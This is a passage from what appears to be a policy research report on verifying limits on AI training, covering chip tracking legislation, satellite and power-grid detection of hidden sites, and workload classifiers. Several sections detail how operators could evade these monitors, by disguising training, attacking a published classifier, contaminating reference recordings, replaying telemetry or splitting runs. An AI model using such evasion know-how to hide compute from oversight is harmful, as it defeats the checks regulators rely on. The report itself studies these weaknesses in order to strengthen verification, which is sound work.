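The secretary would have to report to Congress on suitable mechanisms within 210 days of enactment, propose rules within 270 days and finalize them within a year. A review of stronger mechanisms would follow within two years, and the secretary could then take up to two more years to require them. If the act became law in December 2026, basic checks might not begin until December 2027 and stronger ones until December 2030.

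Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the March version for these long deadlines, several of which had doubled since the original bill. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also notes that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, which might give an owner time to remove chips before the auditors arrive. Both criticisms still apply to the June text, which also weakens a reporting duty. The March version required the final rule to make companies report any chip whose location they could not confirm, but under the June text the rule "may" include that duty. If the secretary left it out, the government might never learn that a chip had stopped responding to location checks.

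The act could also lead to the first official register of AI chips abroad, if the secretary chooses to create one. The June text allows the department to record each exported chip's location and current user, and to demand the information it needs from anyone in the supply chain. Rehman argues that this record should be compulsory, partly because a later treaty could use it. That seems right, since the record would be much harder to put together after several more years of sales.

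Even a complete record would lack most of the information needed to enforce a limit on use. The act is aimed at smuggling and does not cover what chips compute. The June text exempts all chips inside the United States, so a company with 100,000 H100s in American data centres would have nothing to report. It also exempts manufacturers that make chips to other companies' designs, as TSMC does, so the record would begin when a finished chip is exported. The text does not direct the secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence or physical changes to the chip for location checks.

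The secretary could also waive the requirements altogether, including on the ground that enough foreign chips are on the market for the checks to unduly burden American competitiveness. A large supply of Chinese chips could therefore weaken a register both by going unrecorded and by giving the United States a reason to stop recording its own chips.

Chipmakers dispute that the checks are feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, gave a different account in an interview MIT Technology Review published on 12 November. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports Foster as saying that Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing but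 reacted to the technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request to confirm this, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill. It is also compatible with part of the industry's complaint, since engineers can be confident that they can build something nobody has yet tested across millions of chips. "Infeasible" is harder to defend as a description of the June text, which requires only techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment and would allow an in-person audit.

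In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips' performance across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia confirmed this capability to Reuters but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. The software suggests that collecting location data from willing customers is practical. It is weak evidence that Nvidia could locate chips whose holders did not cooperate, because a smuggler would have no reason to run the software.

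The other objection concerns security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks would give attackers new weaknesses to exploit in the systems the chips run. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly forbids back doors and kill switches. This overstates the June text, which says only that the act does not direct the secretary to require them or to meaningfully undermine a chip's security. The added risk would depend on the firmware. Audits would avoid that risk but would require more visits.

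By early December the bill had a good chance of becoming law. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill (US House of Representatives, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). It includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The Business Times reported on 9 December that the Chip Security Act was one of three export-control bills in the House's final version, and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. Nvidia had announced expanded export-control programmes on 30 November (Dille, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*, 2026). The checks remain a proposal until both chambers vote and the president signs,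 and negotiators may have changed details of the June wording.

### Finding large sites from above

Unregistered chips still need a building with power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 MW, are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect.

Cooling equipment explains most of the difference. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a row of towers stands out in a satellite image. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container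 that looks like any other from outside.

The evidence for the 10 MW line comes from a single study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, in which Joshua Clymer tested a classifier for finding data centres in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to show where detection fails, and intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images and more staff. A search of a whole country would also depend on how often the classifier mistook ordinary buildings for data centres, since inspectors would have to follow up each mistake.

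Even large sites may escape detection if they are deliberately concealed. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s perform 10^25 FLOP in a month, and about 80,000 perform 10^27 FLOP in a year. A well-hidden site could therefore break any of the proposed bans on training. Satellites would probably detect an unconcealed site large enough to break a 10^27 FLOP ban within a year, but they could easily miss the 1,000 chips needed to break a 10^24 FLOP ban in a month.

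Other methods can narrow the search. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures from better angles, but they need permission to fly over the site. Intercepting internet traffic helps little, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Seismic and acoustic sensors can pick up the vibration of pumps and fans, even underground, but someone has to place them nearby, so they are useful for checking a site already under suspicion.

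### Finding small sites through the power grid

Electricity meters may reveal sites that satellites miss. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) studied a cluster of 16 H100s, the smallest that would require monitoring under Scher and colleagues' draft. In use, each chip and its share of the server draw about 1 kW. Cooling adds roughly 60%, so the site draws about 26 kW, as much as 20 average American households. Parshall concludes that such a site could not be mistaken for a home.

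An undeclared training site could more easily pass for a business. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kW on average. But most businesses use far less power at night, and their average load is typically about half their peak. A training site runs around the clock, so its average is close to its peak. Parshall examined measurements from 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kW and found that only six (0.8%) had an average above 90% of their peak in a typical month. Inspectors could visit the few buildings with this profile.

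This is more optimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten, who find no distinctive power signature even for a site with 100 chips. They mostly compare the size of the load, and note that telecom centres and refrigerated warehouses also run day and night. Parshall's measurements suggest that such buildings are rare enough to check individually. But the measurements come from a convenience sample of buildings that used at least twice as much power as the 16-chip site, so the rate could differ among smaller buildings.

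Utilities have already found hidden loads of this size. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 GWh of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that they did so at about 4,000 sites drawing 20 to 40 kW each. The utility BC Hydro placed meters at several levels of its network and compared the power entering each branch with the power its customers paid for. It reduced theft by more than 80%. In Sacramento, the municipal utility gave police lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kW on average, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued over the practice.

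An operator is harder to find if it pays for its electricity and puts the chips behind a larger business's meter. Parshall assumes that the business must use at least five times as much power as the chips to avoid attention, which leaves about 235,000 possible hosts in the United States for a 16-chip site. Inspectors could not tell from the meter readings which hosts had hidden chips, so they would visit hosts at random.

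A large run split into such small sites needs many of them, and inspectors need to find only one. If they visit n of N possible hosts and k hosts conceal a site, the chance that they miss every site is about (1 − n/N)^k. A run of 10^26 FLOP finished within two years would need 131 sites. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, inspectors would have to visit about 5,300 of the 235,000 hosts, or 2,650 a year. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, does about 30,000 inspections a year.

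| Size of hidden run | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year | Inspections a year in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,000 | 40,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,650 | 6,750 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

In the worst case, the operator hides small sites behind businesses much larger than necessary. All the figures assume that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips.

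The table stops just short of the strictest proposed ban. With the same formula and chip speeds, a run of 10^24 FLOP needs only two 16-chip sites, and inspectors would have to make about 91,000 visits a year, three times as many as OSHA makes. Random inspection therefore works best against the largest runs, which need the most hosts, and becomes impractical close to the level where Scher and colleagues would set their limit.

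The more an operator stands to gain from cheating, the higher the chance of detection needs to be. In Parshall's model, a rational operator cheats only if the probability of being caught is below gain / (gain + penalty). If a developer valued a secret frontier model at 19 times the penalty, inspectors would need a 95% chance of catching the developer to deter it. A developer who expected the model to bring lasting military or commercial dominance might value it even more. Raising the chance from 95% to 99% would take about 1.4 times as many inspections.

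More efficient chips would weaken the method. A newer air-cooled Nvidia server provides about 18 H100-equivalents for 18 kW, including cooling, and liquid-cooled machines need less power. Parshall also leaves out sites that generate their own power. Koopmanschap and Barten consider on-site generation a fairly easy way to avoid the grid at any scale. Fuel deliveries or solar panels might reveal such a site, but the utility's meters would not.

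Splitting a run also means more people know about it. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip site needs a technician's visit about once a year, so the 131 sites would keep at least one or two people busy. Hosts, electricians and internet installers might also notice unusual equipment. Any of these people could become a whistleblower. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five would protect whistleblowers and six would use satellites to search for hidden sites.

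All of Parshall's results assume that inspectors can trust the meter readings, as they could when a government polices companies on its own territory. A government hiding its own site could alter the readings before a foreign inspector saw them. The inspector would then have to rely on satellite images, which can be taken without that government's permission, and on people willing to talk.

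## Telling training from other work by telemetry and electrical current

Registers and location checks cannot show whether chips are training a model, so a verifier needs other evidence. Training draws power in a characteristic pattern. Four studies published between June and November 2026 examined how well a verifier could recognise this pattern, including when an operator tries to hide it.

### The rhythm of training

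Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of examples through the model to get its predictions. In the backward pass, they calculate how each weight should change to reduce the errors, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. They then update the weights and begin the next batch. Inference needs only forward passes, so training takes about three times as much computation for the same amount of text. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) argues that an operator can shift the energy this computation uses but cannot avoid using it without giving up the weight updates.

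Large training runs also cause regular swings in power draw. Thousands of chips each process part of the batch, then wait for one another while they combine their results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) includes readings from a large production job at Microsoft. Chips can draw close to their maximum power while they compute and close to idle power while they exchange results. Across a data centre the swings can reach tens of megawatts, and most of them repeat between 0.2 and 3 times a second. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a large cluster's power draw may fall by 80–95% in a fraction of a second at the end of a training step. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows a similar pattern, close to a square wave, in eight servers training a 70-billion-parameter model.

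The rhythm is strong enough to reach the public grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that the utility Dominion found an oscillation of about 0.4 cycles per second in a year of grid recordings and at first took it for a stability problem.

Inference has no such shared rhythm. A server reads each prompt in a short burst of heavy computation, called prefill, then generates the reply piece by piece in a phase called decode, which depends more on memory speed. Requests arrive at different times and the server keeps adding and removing them, so fluctuations in power draw partly cancel out across many chips.

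Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because much of it consists of generating attempts, which is a form of inference. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) collects measurements in which generating attempts took between 49% and more than 90% of the time. The chips run the same software for this as they do when serving customers. None of the four studies lists reinforcement learning among its workloads, although developers rely on it to train reasoning models.

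### Readings from the chip itself

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already report, collected once a second. The readings cover how busy the processor and memory are, the amount of memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data entering and leaving the chip. None of them exposes weights, training data or code, and collecting them does not noticeably slow the chip.

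The sample consisted of 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia processor, six for data centres and three for consumers. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Nearly half of the training runs, 421, were disguised.

On an H100, Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of non-training work and found that 35% had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range of training, so a simple rule would not have separated the two. They therefore calculated 166 statistics for each short window of readings, many describing how the readings changed over time. A random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, used these statistics to classify the chip as training or not.

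With 30-second windows, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of training windows and mistook 3.06% of the others for training. It also worked on types of chip it had no data from. When Rahman and Tajdari left out each type in turn, accuracy on ordinary workloads stayed above 99%. Accuracy was much lower when they trained the classifier on a single consumer card and applied it to data-centre chips, but a regulator would have no reason to do that.

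Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier on disguises, which were harder to detect. In each of five rounds, they designed disguises that exploited its weaknesses, then retrained it with the new examples. The original classifier, trained only on ordinary work, missed one disguise completely. After retraining, it recognised every disguise it had examples of. Because a real operator would try something new, they also withheld each of the 20 families of disguise from retraining in turn. The average detection rate was 95.2% for families designed without access to the classifier, and 92.2% when families designed with access were included. The rate for the hardest family was 42.6%.

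That family came from the fifth round, in which the evader could study the classifier's inner workings. Before retraining, such disguises escaped detection up to 94% of the time. A regulator would therefore have to keep its classifier secret and replace it if it leaked. Rahman and Tajdari have published theirs so that others can attack it, which is sensible for research but would be risky for a system in use.

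Disguised training was easier to recognise when it used several chips, because the chips also had to exchange data in the way training requires. The detection rate in these cases was at least 99.6%. This is encouraging because large training runs need many chips, but the largest machine in the study had eight.

### A probe on the power cable

An operator that controls a machine can falsify what its chips report. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) therefore measured a side channel. They placed a Rogowski coil, a loop that picks up the magnetic field around a cable, on the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second.

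The dataset contained 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 25 kinds of non-AI work and 17 open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. The classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models not used to train it. Always guessing the most common class would have been right 55% of the time.

The weight update was the most recognisable part of training. It appears to depend on memory speed rather than arithmetic, so the current dips and fluctuates differently than during the forward and backward passes. A cheaper instrument that samples less often might detect this too, since accuracy stayed above 92% when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256.

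Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. They tested a classifier on each disguise after giving it examples of only the other three. It recognised at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth. Adding a test for the brief dip during the weight update raised detection to at least 98%. They designed this test after learning which disguise escaped detection, so its success is weak evidence that it would work on untried disguises. They also set it to cause no extra false alarms on the ordinary recordings, but it did cause some when they calibrated it on one set of recordings and applied it to another.

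The disguises reduced training speed by 28–69% in the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp list the slowdown. A month-long run would take about six weeks at the lower figure and more than three months at the higher one. The operator could make up the time by using more chips, but would then have to hide the additional chips too.

Gargiulo and Kulp's results look better than Rahman and Tajdari's on the hardest disguise, but the two studies used different disguises, models and chips. Gargiulo and Kulp's comparison also misstates the telemetry classifier's average accuracy on unfamiliar disguises, including those designed with access to the classifier. The correct average is 92.2%, not 98.2%, which was the classifier's accuracy on the whole sample.

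### Recording only the permitted work

Both classifiers depend on examples of training, and an operator can always invent a disguise that the examples do not cover. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead modelled only the work the operator had declared and flagged anything that differed from it. Hidden training then has to look like the declared work to escape detection, which is harder than looking unlike ordinary training.

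Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters. The permitted work was prefill, decode and idling. For each five-second window, the monitor scores how unusual the current is compared with recordings of permitted work. It raises an alarm when the scores for three of five consecutive windows exceed a threshold. It flagged at least 99.9% of individual windows of prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways.

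In a test of continuous use on one day of recordings, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference. The episodes lasted between five seconds and four minutes. An alarm was already active when 47 of them began, and the median detection delay for the others was 3.0 seconds. All 188 used the same kind of disguise, and the study did not include the kind that had caused the most trouble in the two earlier studies.

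The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It raised none during the 0.475 hours of declared inference, but that period is so short that Kimpson calculates the true rate during inference could be as high as 6.3 alarms an hour. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 27,000 a day at a site with 10,000 chips.

An alarm here shows only that the chip did something its operator had not declared, which might be training, a physics simulation or an honest change of plan. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but does not establish a violation.

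### When the reference recording is wrong

The method depends on reference recordings of permitted work. Kimpson used one set to build the model of normal work and a second to choose the threshold, a score exceeded by only 5% of that second set's windows.

If a permitted workload is missing from both sets, the monitor flags it as suspicious. Without recordings of an idle chip, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time. Kimpson calls this a loud failure because the verifier cannot overlook it.

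The monitor fails silently if the workload is missing from the first set but present in the second. The workload's unusual scores then raise the threshold, so hidden training falls below it. When idling was left out of only the first set, the monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training. It also raised no alarms on permitted work, so it appeared to be working.

An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by training while the verifier makes the recordings. Once training makes up about 5% of the windows that set the threshold, the threshold falls within the range of scores that training produces. If the first set of recordings includes training, the model treats training as normal. When training made up 7% of that set, the monitor no longer flagged a run of ordinary full fine-tuning.

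The verifier can test the monitor by running known training and seeing whether the monitor flags it. This would have exposed the monitor that had idling missing from one set, since it flagged only 0.17% of openly run training. But the monitor with a slightly contaminated threshold would have passed, because it still flagged more than 99% of open training while missing a hidden run. The known training has to resemble whatever the operator might be hiding, which brings back some of the guesswork the method was meant to avoid.

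A verifier would therefore have to make sure the operator cannot train during the recordings. Kimpson compares this to nuclear disarmament, where inspectors can check a warhead against a template but must first establish that the template is genuine. The recordings should also span several days. In an exploratory test, comparison with a short recording from one session wrongly flagged 29% of the same inference work on other days. A company that serves many models would need recordings of every declared workload, and nobody has measured what that would cost.

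### One meter for a whole facility

Putting a probe on every chip would be a large undertaking in a data centre with 100,000 chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, examined whether a single meter on the facility's power supply could be enough to detect training. They had no measurements from a real facility, because companies keep such data confidential, so all their results on detection come from simulation. They simulated training with a model from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), which draws on published measurements. The model of inference is their own, and they have not checked it against real readings.

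Kimpson and colleagues search for a rhythm of about one cycle per second. The rhythm drifts during a run because a slow or overheated chip delays all the others, so a search for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Their method, adapted from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy, divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames, measures the strength of each frequency in each frame, and looks for a path through the frames that stays on strong frequencies without large jumps. A high score means that a rhythm persisted while drifting slowly.

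The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training with a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings, and detection stayed at 95% or more in 43 of them. The strongest disguise they found hid 73% of five-minute windows. A verifier could watch for much longer than five minutes, however, and combine the evidence by converting each window into a factor:

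factor = 1 / (2√p)

Here p is the share of innocent windows that score at least as high. A window with a score that only 1% of innocent windows reach has a factor of 5, and one with a typical innocent score has a factor of about 0.7. The verifier multiplies the factors as the windows come in and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. Five consecutive windows with a factor of 5 would be enough. For an innocent facility, the product tends to shrink, so the chance of a false alarm should stay below about one in 1,000 however long the verifier watches.

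Against the strongest disguise, this rule caught 44% of simulated runs within an hour and 87% within a day. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 days of innocent work. More time would not have caught most of the remaining runs, because in 25 of the 200 disguised runs the evidence did not build up on average.

The disguise made training less efficient, though it did not slow the chips. In an experiment with a 30-million-parameter model, disguised training took 93% more compute to reach the same result, or 81% more after careful tuning. Training with a related but less effective disguise took 267% more. Nobody knows whether the increase would be similar for a frontier model, but a developer with plenty of spare chips might accept it.

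A more serious problem is that operators have good reasons to remove the rhythm anyway, since large power swings can damage generators and destabilise the grid. The utility Southern Company limits swings to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam. Such a limit might leave enough of a signal, since detection in the simulations hardly suffered when the supply equipment removed half of the swing. But *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that removed the training pulses completely while reducing performance by less than 3%. If batteries smooth the supply, a verifier could put a meter between them and the chips, but this would not help with software that evens out the power draw of the chips themselves.

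Innocent work can also have a rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues mention large batches of offline inference, servers that handle only prefill, and a cycle that an Nvidia A100's own power management produced, repeating 0.31–0.45 times per second. A facility might also be allowed small training runs, and its meter would pick up their rhythm.

### Why most alarms could be false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose that a verifier uses Rahman and Tajdari's classifier to check one window from each of 100,000 jobs, and that 100 of these jobs, or one in 1,000, are hidden training. At 98.9% recall, the classifier flags 99 of them. It also flags 3.06% of the 99,900 innocent jobs, or about 3,057. Only 99 of 3,156 flags are correct, which is about 3%. In general:

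share of correct flags = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of jobs that are hidden training, r is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the share of innocent jobs that it flags. In Rahman and Tajdari's own sample, 97% of flags were correct, because more than half of the runs were training.

Checking more windows can greatly improve accuracy. If errors in different windows were independent, requiring flags in two windows would make 51% of accusations correct, and requiring three would make 97% correct. But requiring a flag in every window would let disguised jobs escape, so a verifier would do better to count flags. Suppose a disguised job triggers a flag in 43% of its windows and an innocent job in 3%. Over 20 windows, or ten minutes, a verifier that required at least five flags would catch 97% of disguised jobs and accuse about 0.03% of innocent ones.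 Acting on a single flag would be a mistake, because about 96% of innocent jobs would have at least one after 100 windows.

Real errors are not independent. An innocent job that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in the next. When it does, watching the job for longer only makes the verifier more confident in a wrong answer. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their published recordings and applied the version trained on disguises to new recordings of prefill. The classifier flagged every window as training. It was somewhat less accurate than the original, but the result shows how an error can repeat indefinitely.

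A follow-up inspection helps most when it uses a different kind of evidence. If inspectors compared the 3,156 flagged jobs with customer records, and this cleared 95% of the innocent jobs while keeping 95% of the hidden training jobs flagged, about 94 violations and 153 innocent jobs would remain, so 38% of the remaining flags would be correct. A more intrusive check would be practical for those 247 jobs but might not be for all 3,156. The verifier can also dismiss flags on jobs that the operator had already declared as training and check those jobs against the declaration instead.

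The right threshold depends on who uses it. As Rahman and Tajdari note, a regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alarms, while a cloud company would want to avoid accusing its customers.

### Telemetry or an external probe

Who controls the readings may matter more than a few percentage points of classifier accuracy. An operator with full control of a machine could invent telemetry, or replay old readings from permitted work while the chips train. A better classifier cannot fix this, because replayed readings are real records of permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore apply to a hostile operator only if protection inside the chip prevents tampering.

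They apply more directly to a cloud company that monitors its customers. A customer who rents a machine controls the software that runs on it but not the underlying system. The company can therefore collect the readings itself, but the regulator then has to trust the company.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores another method, meant for cases where the verifier can trust neither the chip nor the machine around it. The method measures how long the chip takes to do certain work and how it responds to pressure on its memory, and looks for signs that something else is using the chip. These signs indicate how heavily the chip is in use, which is less specific than recognising training.

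| | Telemetry from the chip | Probe on the chip's power cable | Meter on the facility's supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the readings | The operator, unless the chip prevents tampering | The verifier | The verifier |
| Readings per second in the studies | 1 | 200,000 to 10 million | 20, with 2 sufficient |
| Equipment to install | None | One probe per chip, as tested | One meter per facility, as simulated |
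| Evidence so far | Nine types of Nvidia processor, up to eight at once | One H200 in each of two studies | Simulation |
| Main weakness | Forged or replayed readings | Physical access to every chip | Power smoothing |

An operator might object that the verifier could use its probe to steal the model, a disadvantage that the table leaves out. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which attackers used physical side channels to recover a model's structure and weights, and even users' text. Slower readings would probably reduce this risk with little loss of accuracy.

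The two kinds of evidence are more useful together. Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's reported power with the power drawn at the wall for 49 workloads on a desktop computer. The difference was 68–80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180–230 watts for work disguised in four ways, because the disguises kept the computer's main processor busy. A verifier with only the chip's telemetry would have missed this extra power. An operator trying to evade both checks would have to forge telemetry that matched the verifier's own meter readings.

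### What nobody has tested

No study has measured a cluster of more than one server. Detection might well improve with size, because the power swings of all the chips in a synchronised run add up, while unrelated fluctuations partly cancel. With 10,000 chips, the training signal should be 10,000 times as strong as with one, but independent noise should be only about 100 times as strong. This prediction leaves out the cooling systems, batteries and other customers in real facilities, which could obscure the signal.

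A large facility could also make a smaller run harder to find. Kimpson and colleagues simulated no case in which training made up less than 20% of a facility's AI load. A 10^24 FLOP run completed in a month would need a thousand H100s, which would account for only about 1% of the load in a data centre with 100,000 chips. One meter on the main supply might be adequate for a ban at 10^27 FLOP but useless for one at 10^24, unless the verifier also metered smaller groups of chips.

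All the chips in these experiments were made by Nvidia. Rahman and Tajdari list AMD, Huawei, Google and Amazon as makers whose chips still need testing. An agreement that included China would need results for Huawei's chips in particular, and those results would have to come from Huawei's own telemetry or from new recordings of current.

The operators in these studies were also weaker than a government or a large AI company would be. Rahman and Tajdari built their disguises with a standard software framework rather than custom low-level code for the chips. Kimpson did not let the operator adjust its disguises to the monitor. In the facility simulations, the operator knew how the detector worked but used only one disguise at a time. A determined developer could combine disguises and test thousands of variants on its own chips before starting a forbidden run. The case for deterrence depends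 heavily on how much training speed such a developer would have to give up, which is unknown.

A verifier who recognised that an operator was training a model would still not know how large the run was. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone put only a loose limit on how much computation an operator could hide. If the operator had already declared a training run of permitted size, detecting training would add little, and the verifier would have to check the declared run itself.

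## Checking declared training runs with snapshots, inspections and re-running

A verifier checking a declared run needs evidence that connects the operator's account to what the chips computed. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed taking that evidence from the model's weights. Each chip would keep traces of the weights it had held. Inspectors would collect the traces from a random sample of chips, and the operator would have to show the training that produced each trace.

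### From a snapshot to a verified run

A large model does not fit into one chip's memory, so each chip in a training cluster holds only part of the weights, called a shard. The shard changes at every training step. In Shavit's scheme, firmware (the low-level software that controls a chip) interrupts the work at random moments and copies the shard to the operator's storage. If the operator could predict these moments, it could put other weights in memory beforehand.

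The firmware also computes a hash of the shard, which is a short string of fixed length. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct different data that gives it too. The hash does not reveal the weights, but it commits the operator to them, because only the original shard will match if inspectors ask for it later. The chip either keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it, sends it to a server that the verifier trusts, and waits for a receipt before resuming work.

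The operator keeps a transcript of each run. The transcript contains the training code and settings, the random seed, the data in the order the model saw them, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals. The verifier at first receives only hashes of these records. The operator has to keep transcripts of small runs too, because a shard without a transcript could come from a run of any size.

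Inspectors then choose chips at random and read the hashes stored on them. For each hash, the operator supplies the shard and the transcript that is supposed to explain it. A computer that both sides trust starts from one of the recorded checkpoints, trains on the recorded data, and compares the result with the shard. If the two match, the verifier can check whether the transcript complies with the rule. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

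A verified transcript reveals much more than a power reading. It shows the total compute, the training data, the share of reinforcement learning and, if the verifier runs tests on the final weights, the model's abilities. It can also show which weights a run started from, which the verifier needs to know to enforce a limit on further training of existing models. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that a known generator produces from a short seed, so that nobody could report one long run as several short ones. A rule that allowed some further training would need an exception for runs that start from a declared model, whose hash the verifier could check.

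Snapshots could slow large runs. Shavit's example uses 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, and chips that train together may all have to wait while one is frozen for a snapshot. With 100,000 chips, one would freeze about every nine seconds. If each freeze stopped the whole run for a second, the run would lose about 12% of its time. A verifier could ask for fewer snapshots per chip in such a run, since inspectors would have more chips to search for a snapshot.

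### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run and saved a snapshot of it. Shavit gives the number of chips they must sample in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × Tm / T

- s is the number of chips inspected per period
- p is the desired probability of catching the run
- H is the threshold in FLOP
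- a is the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day
- T is the length of the run in days
- C is the number of chips the operator has
- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day
- Tm is the length of the monitoring period in days
- e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

H / (aTC) is the share of the operator's chips that the run needs at full speed. The expression 1 − e^(−f × Tm) is the chance that a chip saves at least one snapshot in a period.

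An operator with 100,000 H100s would need about 3,820 of them, or 3.8%, to finish a training run at a threshold of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days. If each chip saves 0.1 snapshots a day on average, 95% of the chips used in the run will have saved at least one within 30 days, so a chip chosen at random from the operator's total has a 3.6% chance of providing evidence. For a 90% chance of detecting the run, inspectors need to check about 62 chips every 30 days, or about 760 a year. Shavit's table lists 771, which is the result for a run that lasts 365 days.

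If a verifier treated the world's roughly 20 million AI chips as one stock of H100s, the same run would require about 154,000 inspections a year. In both cases inspectors would check less than 1% of the chips each year. Shavit expects one inspector to inspect at least 1,000 chips a year, so the work would take about 154 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

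The threshold makes a much larger difference. The following figures use the same formula, with 90% detection and 30-day runs except where noted:

| Threshold | Inspections a year, 100,000 H100s | Inspections a year, 20 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 7,600 | 1.5 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 750 | 153,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 6, for a run lasting a year | 1,500 |

A worldwide ban at 10^24 FLOP would therefore need about 1,500 inspectors, while a ban at 10^27 would need two. The global figures matter even if each operator is small, because several operators could each contribute a few chips to a shared run. To address this, Shavit proposes sampling all operators as if they were one.

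Changing the number of chips does little to help an operator avoid detection. Using fewer chips for longer reduces the chance of detection by less than 5%, even if the run takes 100 times as long, because the longer run gives inspectors more opportunities to find one of the chips. Using more chips for a shorter time never reduces the chance of detection.

The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the threshold, H. A snapshot from the first H operations doesn't prove a breach, since the operator could have stopped there, and a run that goes only slightly over the threshold leaves very little time to take a snapshot that would. Shavit suggests setting H at half the real limit, which roughly doubles the number of inspections. But a snapshot showing that a run had passed half the limit would not yet show a breach of the limit itself. The lower threshold works best where operators already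 need approval for runs too small to be banned, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose, because an unapproved run would then be an offence before it reached the limit.

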